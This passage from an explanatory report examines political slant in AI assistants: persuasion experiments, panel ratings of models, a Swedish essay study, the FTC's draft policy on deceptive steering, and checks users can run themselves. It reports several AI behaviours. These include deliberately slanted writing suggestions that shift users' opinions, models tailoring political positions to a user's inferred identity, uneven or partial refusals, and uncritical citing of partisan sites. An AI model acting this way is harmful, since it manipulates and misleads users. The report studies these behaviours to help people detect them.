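### Why one warning worked and the other did not

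The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain the results. Both measured opinion on scales that were four points wide.

| | Writing assistant | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Suggested how to continue the user's sentences | Argued openly against the user's belief |
| What people learned | The AI's suggestions were biased | ChatGPT leaned toward the opposing party |
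| Shift without a warning | Almost half a point | 1.20 points |
| Effect of a warning | No reduction found | 0.27 to 0.34 points less |

The content of a warning seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison held the task constant and found that a warning naming the opposing party reduced persuasion more than a general statement about bias did. Science News compares the warning in the writing experiment to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People can't tell from that kind of disclaimer which claims to doubt, whereas a partisan warning shows them which direction to resist.

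The task may also matter. People who read the partisan warning responded by arguing with the chatbot, but a writing assistant gives its user no opponent to argue with. The user is trying to finish an essay, and may be judging whether a suggestion fits the sentence rather than whether the claim is fair. Warnings might work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions, a possibility raised in the writing-assistant study. Hinterreiter's news experiment gives this idea some support, since highlighting loaded words made people better at finding others later.

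Chance could also explain part of the difference. If the second writing experiment had four equal groups of about 274 people, and individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. A 28% reduction in a half-point shift is only 0.14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. The group sizes and standard deviation are assumed rather than reported, but the calculation is a reason not to conclude that warnings about writing assistants never work. Testing both general and partisan warnings with users of a writing assistant would help to separate these explanations.

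A warning that reduces persuasion isn't necessarily useful, because it can also make people reject good information. In the conversations about economics, the chatbot presented the prevailing expert view, and the partisan warnings made people less likely to accept it. Experts can be wrong, and some of the six beliefs are partly matters of political judgment. But if a warning works by making people distrust everything the assistant says, it will make sound arguments less persuasive as well as slanted ones.

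The warnings also worked even though they contradicted each other, with Republicans reading that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats reading that it leaned right. Both groups then resisted the same kind of correction, with no significant difference between them, although the study was too small to compare the parties reliably. The warnings seem to have made people readier to object without making them better at telling slanted answers from fair ones. A politician's false accusation of bias might have the same effect.

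None of the partisan warnings told people that the assistant favored their own side. Users are least likely to notice that slant, and a warning about it might not make them resist the assistant's answers much, because people have little reason to argue with an answer they already agree with.

### When a change of opinion isn't a sign of slant

In the writing experiments, the researchers built the slant into the assistant themselves, so they knew what had changed people's views. When an ordinary assistant changes someone's views, the cause could be slant or good arguments.

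*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of ordinary models with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If people's views shift in similar directions after talking to a chatbot, its influence may resemble that of careful discussion.

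The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the design of AI chatbots. Each participant used one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

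After people discussed the issues, their average views on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This held for both general political issues (p = 0.02) and questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern, so simply using a chatbot or answering the questions twice can't explain it.

This is good evidence against treating every change of opinion as a sign of slant, but it doesn't show that the models were neutral. Suppose a deliberative poll moved people half a point to the left on climate policy and a chatbot moved them a full point. The extra half point might come from slant, even though both changes were in the same direction. The organizers of a deliberative poll also choose the briefing materials and experts, so the polls could share some of the models' leanings. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge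 that no process can be completely free of bias.

In the original deliberative polls, the gap between the average views of Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but after the chatbot conversations it barely changed (an increase of 0.03). The researchers suggest that sycophancy might explain this difference, since a chatbot may challenge people less than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they did not test this explanation.

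About 44% of the people who discussed an issue with the chatbot said it had changed their views. People acknowledged influence much more often here than in the writing experiments, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people can identify causes that are conspicuous and plausible, as a conversation about a policy is. But the questions differed, and people may find it easier to admit that a discussion was informative than that an autocomplete tool changed their thinking.

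The 44% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Participants' opinions of the models were no better a guide to the models' influence. They rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most measures, such as how accurate, compelling and enjoyable its answers were, but the researchers found no reliable differences in how the six models changed people's views.

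## How accurate are users' ratings of an assistant's neutrality?

One person's rating of an assistant's neutrality may reflect the person more than the assistant. Averaging thousands of ratings should remove much of that error, and a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this on a large scale. The study measured perceived slant, the tilt people report when they rate answers. It is harder to establish how closely perceived slant matches slant measured in other ways.

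### Ten thousand Americans rate 24 models

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers wanted answers like those typical users might see, which ideology quizzes don't produce. They also asked respondents what else they would ask the models, and added some of those questions to the study.

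A total of 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them, and judged their political slant. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 each.

Readers who compare two answers can notice an omission they would miss if they read only one. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because execution leaves no second chance, but it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw its answer as left-leaning, though they may have been reacting to its open support for abolition rather than to what it left out.

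Raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker left-wing slant in the models of seven of them.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by xAI's, despite xAI's promises of unbiased answers. Google's had the weakest. The averages for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, but this ratio is unreliable because Google's average is so close to zero that a slight change in it can double or halve the ratio.

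These results came out in May 2025. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* introduced a website where anyone can look them up. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, describes a later round of ratings of major models released by late summer 2025. This time raters judged Grok the most left-leaning and saw every major model except Gemini as noticeably left of center. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties.

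Two rounds only months apart therefore put different companies at the top. Developers have released many models since, so neither ranking is a reliable guide to the assistants people use in December 2026.

### What an instruction to be neutral changes

Raters, especially Republicans, saw less left-wing slant when models were instructed to take a neutral stance. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Raters judged the neutral answers to be higher in quality and were more inclined to trust them.

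The neutral answer from one of Google's models described Americans as divided on the death penalty and gave strong arguments on both sides. Across the study, neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex".

The instruction may therefore have changed both how fairly the answers covered the two sides and how hesitant they sounded. If raters responded to the coverage, their ratings reflected a real reduction in slant. But if they responded to the tone, adding "this is a complex issue" to an answer could get it rated neutral even if it still omitted one side's best argument.

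Separating the effects of hedging and balance would take another experiment, in which some people rate one-sided answers with hedging added and others rate balanced answers written in confident language. Hedging alone might not make an answer seem more neutral, since just toning down the language made no difference to readers in the earlier experiment on news items.

Even sincere hedging can be a mistake. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that it was up to each person to decide. This answer is absurd, even though it treats both sides equally. Google quickly fixed the problem.

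AI judges may treat hedging differently than human raters do. When Anthropic used Claude to compare answers to requests from opposing sides, Claude marked some pairs as uneven because an answer acknowledged that the issue was complex but gave no specific detail. A person who sees only that answer might well call it neutral.

### How far raters agree with each other

Ratings are reliable if different raters agree, and valid if they match an independent measure. A bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms is reliable but not valid.

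Individual raters can disagree a great deal and still produce a reliable average. If r is the typical correlation between two people's ratings of the same set of answers, and k is the number of people whose ratings are averaged, then

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The result is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of that size. The table shows it for two assumed levels of agreement.

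| Raters per answer | Individuals barely agree (r = 0.05) | Individuals agree somewhat (r = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

If the 180,126 judgments were spread evenly over the 24 models and 30 topics, each combination would have about 250. With that many judgments, a second panel drawn from the same population would probably give much the same averages, even if its members hardly agreed with one another.

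Agreement between the parties is more informative because it suggests that the hostile media effect doesn't fully explain the ratings. That effect alone should have led Democrats and Republicans to report opposite slants, but they mostly reported a slant in the same direction and differed over how strong it was.

Suppose Republicans place a model 0.6 points left of center and Democrats place it 0.2 points left. If each party sees the model as further from its own side than it is, by the same amount, the model's true position is halfway between, at 0.4. If only the Republicans are wrong, it is 0.2, and if only the Democrats are wrong, it is 0.6. The Democrats' rating is the smallest left lean that fits this usual partisan error. By this reasoning, the models that Democrats rated as left-leaning probably did lean left, unless both parties erred in the same direction.

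### How far the ratings match anything else

Hiding the models' names removed the effect of each company's reputation, but members of both parties might still make the same mistake. If they expect AI in general to lean left, they might read that slant into an ambiguous answer. Averaging more ratings would not correct this error and would make the result look more certain.

An answer that accurately reports the evidence could also look partisan if the evidence favors one side. Hall told Harrison that factually correct statements may not always seem neutral, and that those that do seem neutral may not be correct.

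Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results. Most of their questions concern conflicts between values that facts can't settle, and Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many topics. Choosing such questions reduces the problem but can't remove it, because questions about values often contain factual ones. The death penalty debate, for example, is partly about whether execution is ever just and partly about whether it deters murder, which research can address.

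Whether a claim counts as a fact or a party position also changes over time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong criticizing a Washington Post analysis, uses tariffs as an example. Before Donald Trump, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs tend to do harm. Now that many Republicans favor tariffs, an answer giving the same evidence can count as left-leaning.

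The neutrality instruction gives some evidence that the ratings are valid, since the researchers knew which answers it had produced and the ratings moved in the expected direction. A stricter test would also instruct models to lean left or right by different amounts, then check whether the ratings matched. It would need to include calmly worded answers that are slanted by what they leave out, since raters seem most likely to miss that kind of slant.

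Hall, by contrast, argues that contested political questions have no correct answer against which to measure bias, and that public trust depends on how answers look to the public. If so, the ratings hardly need an external benchmark, because they are a good, direct measure of perceived slant. But, like the balanced-approval standard, they then can't show whether users are detecting slant in the answers themselves.

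The comparison with AI judges has the same problem. In the study, models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. Hall reasonably concludes that AI can't yet stand in for the public. But when people and models disagree, the comparison doesn't show which of them judged the slant correctly.

The researchers also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they judged unslanted. Hall infers that people don't want an AI that echoes their politics. They may prefer balance, but they may also call an answer balanced because they like it, as users of sycophantic chatbots seem to do.

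### Measuring the texts instead

Researchers can also classify what models write without asking readers for their impressions. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) did this for Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. The team, led by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 proposals from online guides that match voters with parties and added 10 of its own. The proposals included adopting the euro and leaving NATO.

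The researchers combined each of the 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They wrote three versions of each request: one asking for text in favor of the proposal, one asking for text against it, and one they classed as neutral. Between July 30 and August 12, 2026, they sent the resulting 24,717 requests to each of six models, for a total of 148,302.

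An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favor of the proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). It set refusals aside. A model's position on a proposal is its average score under the neutral wording. For example, when asked about introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against:

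(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed sharply on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against −0.03 for the others). It was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public and of immediate deportation for minor offenses. ChatGPT's model stood out because most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

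The researchers then measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost exactly as close to the center-right Moderates. Chalmers University of Technology announced the results in October in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which named Grok as the exception.

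### What "the middle" means in the Swedish study

The distance measure can make a neutral model look closer to one party than to others. The voting guides coded every party's position as ±1 or ±2, never 0. A model that wrote only neutral text would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the one with the fewest strong positions. All the distances in the study fall within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92. The models' closeness to the Social Democrats could thus partly reflect that party's milder answers rather than shared politics.

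A model can also end up in the middle by writing one-sided texts that cancel each other out. On average, five of the six models supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok took a consistently conservative position, writing against the third gender and for the repeal (+1.92).

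The most likely reason is that the models tended to argue for whatever proposal they received. The "neutral" wording encouraged this. The paper's example prompt, for instance, is for an argumentative essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. With that wording, no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. A model that always argues for the proposal it is given will look centrist across a balanced list, but someone who asks about only one proposal will get a one-sided text.

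The classifications also depend on a single AI judge. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 texts for two people to classify independently, but that check is not yet complete.

### How both results can be right

The American and Swedish studies seem to disagree, most obviously about Grok. They differ in so many ways that both could be accurate.

| | American ratings | Swedish texts |
|---|---|---|
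| What the models did | Answered political questions | Wrote essays, posts and speeches about proposals |
| Who judged the slant | 10,007 people | One AI judge |
| Point of comparison | Raters' own sense of balance | Positions of eight parties |
| When | Spring and late summer 2025 | July and August 2026 |
| Grok | Second most left-leaning, then the most | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender |

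The political center differs from country to country. An answer defending publicly funded healthcare might seem left-leaning in Texas and unremarkable in Stockholm. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study using a similar text-based method in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. That matches the direction the American raters reported and suggests that the country accounts for part of the disagreement. With only two parties to compare, though, any model that isn't exactly in the middle must be closer to one of them.

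The models also changed. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Musk has said he wants Grok to reflect his own political views more closely, and that the texts show more of those values. A model could have seemed left-leaning to Americans in 2025 and moved right by the following summer. To test this, researchers would need to show the newer answers to a new panel of Americans.

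The methods also measure different things. The Swedish scale records whether a text supports a proposal and how one-sidedly it does so. Two texts could both count as balanced even if one describes migrants with sympathy and the other as a burden. Readers might notice that difference, but they might also overlook a missing argument that a careful classifier would catch. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be stronger evidence about slant in general than either alone.

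### A panel and a single user

One user's opinion of a familiar assistant may be inaccurate even if a panel's average is accurate. The first row of the reliability table above covers single ratings, where agreement with another rater is weakest. A single user also has one political persuasion, so no errors from users with opposing views offset theirs. The user also knows which company made the assistant, which may influence the rating.

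What people are told about a model can affect how they rate it, even after they have used it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each see a web page about one of six models and then complete three tasks with it. The page described the model's abilities accurately, exaggerated them or understated them, and participants' ratings of the model's usefulness and intelligence reflected that description. The study didn't cover politics, but hearing for months that an assistant is "woke" or "truth-seeking" may similarly affect how users rate its neutrality.

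The user has some information that the panel lacks. Panel members rated answers to set questions, whereas a user sees answers to follow-up questions, about private concerns and on topics the researchers did not include. Personalization may also have changed the answers in that user's account. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that his team had examined the models without the history that builds up in regular use, and that studying its effect was a next step.

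If a liberal user finds an assistant balanced but a panel finds that it leans left, the panel is the better guide to how the assistant answers strangers. The user could still be right about the answers they get in their own account.

### Neutrality as a promise to consumers

Users who can't easily check an assistant's neutrality have more reason to rely on what its maker says about it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed treating some hidden political steering of AI as deception. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek public comments on the proposal, which President Trump had called for in an executive order the previous December.

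Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a claim, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In its draft, the FTC reasons that companies sell AI systems as tools for getting good answers, so consumers expect accuracy unless told otherwise. Secretly training a model to distort facts for ideological reasons could therefore be deceptive, even if the company did it to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) quotes a passage about hidden biases that contradict "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality".

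According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's draft statement targets deliberate design choices rather than honest errors. A company could also avoid the problem by telling users, clearly and prominently, that its system puts other goals ahead of their requests.

Neutrality ratings would be weak evidence of this kind of deception. They measure how neutral answers look to the public, not what the developer intended or whether the facts were distorted. A developer that made its model vaguer to improve its ratings might even be steering it away from accuracy, which the draft warns against.

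The main evidence about consumers in the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement is a report that they accept AI answers without checking the facts more than 90% of the time. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, replies that this shows people rely on AI answers but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train their models. To establish those beliefs, the FTC would need surveys or tests of how people interpret the companies' advertising. Sayyed also objects that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a persuasive essay or a disputed historical judgment, and that the proposed statement's examples of ideological steering all concern left-wing aims.

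Sayyed also cites a long-standing FTC principle that the market discourages deception when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, so the agency looks closely before it intervenes in such cases. Many AI services are cheap and people use them constantly, but Sayyed accepts that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. The chatbot experiments suggest that politically slanted answers are among the hardest.

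Other critics want the FTC to drop its AI policy proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*).

PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the FTC hadn't said whether or when it would issue a final version of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The comment period closed on July 31. At the end of August, the statement's official record still described it as a proposal and gave no effective date. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. Any final version would be guidance on how the FTC interprets existing law, not a new binding rule.

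## What can a simple check show a user?

Users can test an assistant for slant themselves in a few minutes, without relying on a panel's ratings or a company's promises. These seven checks need no special training, but each can detect only some forms of slant.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask mirrored questions | Uneven refusals, hedging and effort | Facts missing from both answers |
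| Repeat a question with memory off | Answers tailored to the user | Slant that every user gets |
| Ask a second assistant | Omissions, refusals, odd sources | Slant that both assistants share |
| Ask for the strongest opposing case | Omitted arguments | Arguments that the assistant also leaves out the second time |
| Highlight loaded words | Slanted word choice | Omissions in plain language |
| Check labels on cited sources | Unreliable or partisan publishers | One-sided use of good sources |
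| Look up a public dashboard | A model's average slant, as others judge it | Slant in the user's own account |

### A mirrored pair, step by step

The user sends each of the mirrored questions in a new chat with memory off. If both go into the same chat, the assistant may write the second answer to balance the first.

Consider again the invented city that might raise its minimum wage from $15 to $18. The city's study expects raises for 9,000 workers and 400 fewer jobs. A user pastes those findings into both requests and asks for a 200-word speech, once urging the council to raise the wage and once urging it to keep the wage at $15. Suppose the assistant produces these speeches:

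| | For the raise | Against the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 204 words | 188 words |
| Refusal | None | None |
| Hedging | None | Ends with a note that "economists disagree about these effects" |
| Quality of argument | Gives the figure of 9,000 raises and describes a cleaner who would get one | Says that "some businesses could struggle" |

The difference in length is trivial. A difference would matter if one side got much more effort. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of three detailed paragraphs for one position and bullet points for the other.

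The hedging is more suspicious. The speech for the raise also relies on disputed predictions, so the note belongs in both speeches or neither.

The speeches differ most in the quality of their arguments. The speech against the raise never mentions the 400 jobs, its side's best evidence. A user who supports the raise could easily miss this because they may expect the other side's arguments to be weak. Counting specific facts and examples is safer than judging which speech is more convincing, and here the count is two to none. The user could also show the speech to a friend who opposes the raise. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support, and the friend can judge that better than the user can.

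An assistant might partly refuse the second request by giving a neutral overview of the debate, which looks helpful but isn't the speech the user asked for. AI judges can miss partial refusals. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts for Anthropic, it sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one had not engaged with the request.

A user can't tell slant from chance with a single pair of speeches, since the next pair might differ in the opposite direction. The check also covers only what the assistant does when a user picks a side. An assistant could write two equally strong speeches and still give a one-sided answer to "Should the city raise the minimum wage?", which is probably closer to what most people ask.

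### When the two sides aren't counterparts

The missing job figure suggests slant only because the study contained a good fact for each side. If the study had predicted no job losses, the speech against the raise would have had less evidence to cite, and an assistant that invented a figure to balance the speeches would have been worse than one that left them uneven.

The two requests also aren't exact opposites, because one asks for a change and the other defends the current wage. A speech for cutting the wage to $12 would be closer to the opposite of one for raising it to $18, but nobody in the city may support that cut. The two versions of the test could give different results, and neither version is obviously the right one.

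Before reading the answers, a user can write down which differences the facts would justify. Otherwise, the user can easily excuse a difference that favors their own side and object to one that doesn't.

The questions people actually ask are often even less symmetrical. OpenAI tests its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". On immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers would look quite different, so comparing their length or hedging would reveal little about slant. OpenAI instead grades each answer separately against standards the company has set.

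### How the companies run the test

Anthropic's evaluation, published in November 2025, is a large-scale version of the mirrored pair. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and the requests included essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated whether the model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views, or refused.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Refusals were uncommon, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9%.

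OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation measures five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and strongly worded liberal questions produced more than strongly worded conservative ones. A user who tests an assistant with only calm questions may therefore miss some of its slant.

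Each company graded its own product, chose the questions, defined bias and decided what to publish. Anthropic's judge showed no sign of simply favoring Claude, since it rated two competitors slightly higher. Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

The company also compared its judge with others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness ratings, while human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. High agreement makes the ratings reliable, but they may still not measure even-handedness accurately.

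The criteria may matter more than the judge. Anthropic says it wanted enough criteria to detect bias without setting an impossibly high bar. Phan and colleagues used a harder test, on which the later GPT-5.5 scored only 38% for consistency of tone. To interpret a score of 95%, a user needs to know what criteria the model had to meet.

Outside tests avoid the conflict of interest, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time." That figure combines three problems, so readers can't tell how many answers were slanted.

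### Changing who seems to be asking

A user can check for personalization by asking the same question in their usual account and again with memory turned off. Asking twice each way, as the Princeton researchers did, helps separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. The average shift they found was too small for one person to notice, so similar answers don't prove that memory has no effect.

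Larger differences can appear when the user's politics come up in the conversation. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only the stated identity of the person asking. All six leaned left by default, but their answers changed with the asker's identity. The researchers conclude that standard bias tests partly measure how a model adapts to the identity it infers for the tester.

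In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used a more natural version of this test in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. A scripted user revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's politics. Timoneda counted any response that didn't take a position as a refusal, even if it gave a balanced overview.

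On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused everyone. Grok accommodated conservatives but not liberals. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position for every user.

Someone who sends both halves of a mirrored pair from their own account would miss these differences because the assistant has the same information about the user both times. To look for them, a user can open two new chats with memory off, mention some liberal opinions in one and some conservative opinions in the other, and ask the same question in both. The user also doesn't have to decide whether two political positions are true counterparts, because the question stays the same.

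People who speak two languages can run a similar check by asking the same question in both. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

At the end of each conversation, Timoneda's scripted users asked the system to guess their ideology on a scale from 0 to 10. A user can ask the same question in their usual account to see what the assistant might have inferred about them. An accurate guess shows that the assistant could tailor its answers, but doesn't show that it actually does so.

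### Asking for a second opinion

The checks so far compare an assistant with itself. Asking another company's assistant the same question is a better way to find out what the first one left out. Timoneda's results suggest that the choice of assistant can make a large difference on contested subjects, so a second assistant may answer a question that the first avoids.

If two assistants disagree, a user still can't tell which is slanted, or whether both are. The comparison is useful when only one answer includes a specific fact or argument, because the user can look it up.

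A user can also stay with one assistant and ask it for the strongest case against what it has just written. Assistants often leave out the other side when someone asks for an argument. In Anthropic's test, even the highest-scoring model on this measure, Claude Opus 4.1, acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers.

The second answer may contain an important argument that was missing from the first. But an assistant can produce a plausible objection to almost anything, including a correct account of settled science, so a good opposing case is a sign of slant only if it contains something that a fair first answer would have included.

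The assistant might also leave out the best opposing argument both times. Users are most likely to catch this on a subject they know well, so that is a good place to start. Remembering the result is important because Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that people who can spot a model's errors in their own field may keep trusting it in others.

Ghosh and colleagues propose building the second opinion into the product by showing several characters on screen, each with a different perspective. But the same model would usually write for all the characters, so a fact it tends to omit could be missing from all their answers. The researchers note that few studies have tested such designs with real users.

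### Highlighting loaded words

For this check, a user marks any words in an answer that imply approval or disapproval, then replaces them with plainer ones. If the argument seems weaker after "a wage they can live on" becomes "$18 an hour", the original wording was part of what made it persuasive.

Highlighting helped news readers in Hinterreiter's study find more biased words later, but experts had chosen those highlights. An assistant can highlight biased words in its own answer in seconds, but it may miss the ones it treated as neutral when writing. Another company's assistant might do better, but neither will find much biased wording in calm, careful prose.

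### Checking the sources

When an assistant cites websites, the user can see who publishes them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how much this matters in an audit published in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites styled as local news, six on the left and six on the right.

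Of the 168 answers, 48.2% (about 81) cited at least one partisan site. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published far more during the period, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots preferred left-leaning sources. NewsGuard also built the prompts around particular sites, so the combined 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general.

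A site's name may not show who owns it. The *Juneau Independent* reported that *The Alaska Independent* belongs to American Independent Media and that *The Alaska Navigator* belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The *Juneau Independent* is a local news outlet with no connection to *The Alaska Independent*.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in the problem. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite, and in June it launched a news chatbot that draws only on publishers it has vetted (NewsGuard, 2026). This doesn't make the audit wrong, but NewsGuard chose the prompts and decided which sites to count as partisan.

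The company's labels score a site's reliability out of 100, not its slant. The Russian state news agency TASS gets 15 for spreading false claims, but a site that reports accurately and covers only one party's successes could score much better. A site as new as *The Alaska Independent*, which registered its web address less than four months before the audit, may not have a rating yet.

Users can easily learn more by opening a cited site and reading its other headlines. NPR investigated a network of sites that look like local news and promote Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested. One of the sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but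 all 16 stories it had published were about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. A single story might look like ordinary local news, but the full list makes the site's purpose obvious.

Asking a second assistant might have helped here too. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products did not promote these sites. In NewsGuard's audit, however, Gemini cited a partisan site in 41.7% of its answers.

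The same assistant can also change its sources quickly. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests in which chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site that one person designed to influence their answers about the election. Copilot cited it in 75% of answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude initially relied on established voter guides from nonprofits but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

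A user who switches to an ordinary search engine won't necessarily avoid poor sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports a test run with NewsGuard, found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did.

Even an accurate label on every source can't show whether an assistant has used those sources fairly.

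### Why a dashboard may not match the product

Users can check public dashboards, such as the one showing how Americans rate different models' slant, instead of running their own tests. These dashboards can cover many more answers than one person could read. But the results may be for an older version of the model, or for a system that differs from the one in the user's app.

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send thousands of questions directly to a model. The app that people use can add hidden instructions, memory, web search and filters. Anthropic's evaluation, for example, gave Claude the hidden instructions from its app but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. ChatGPT might therefore score somewhat differently from the 89% reported for GPT-5.

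In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems through both their apps and their developer interfaces. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and answers were slightly more consistent.

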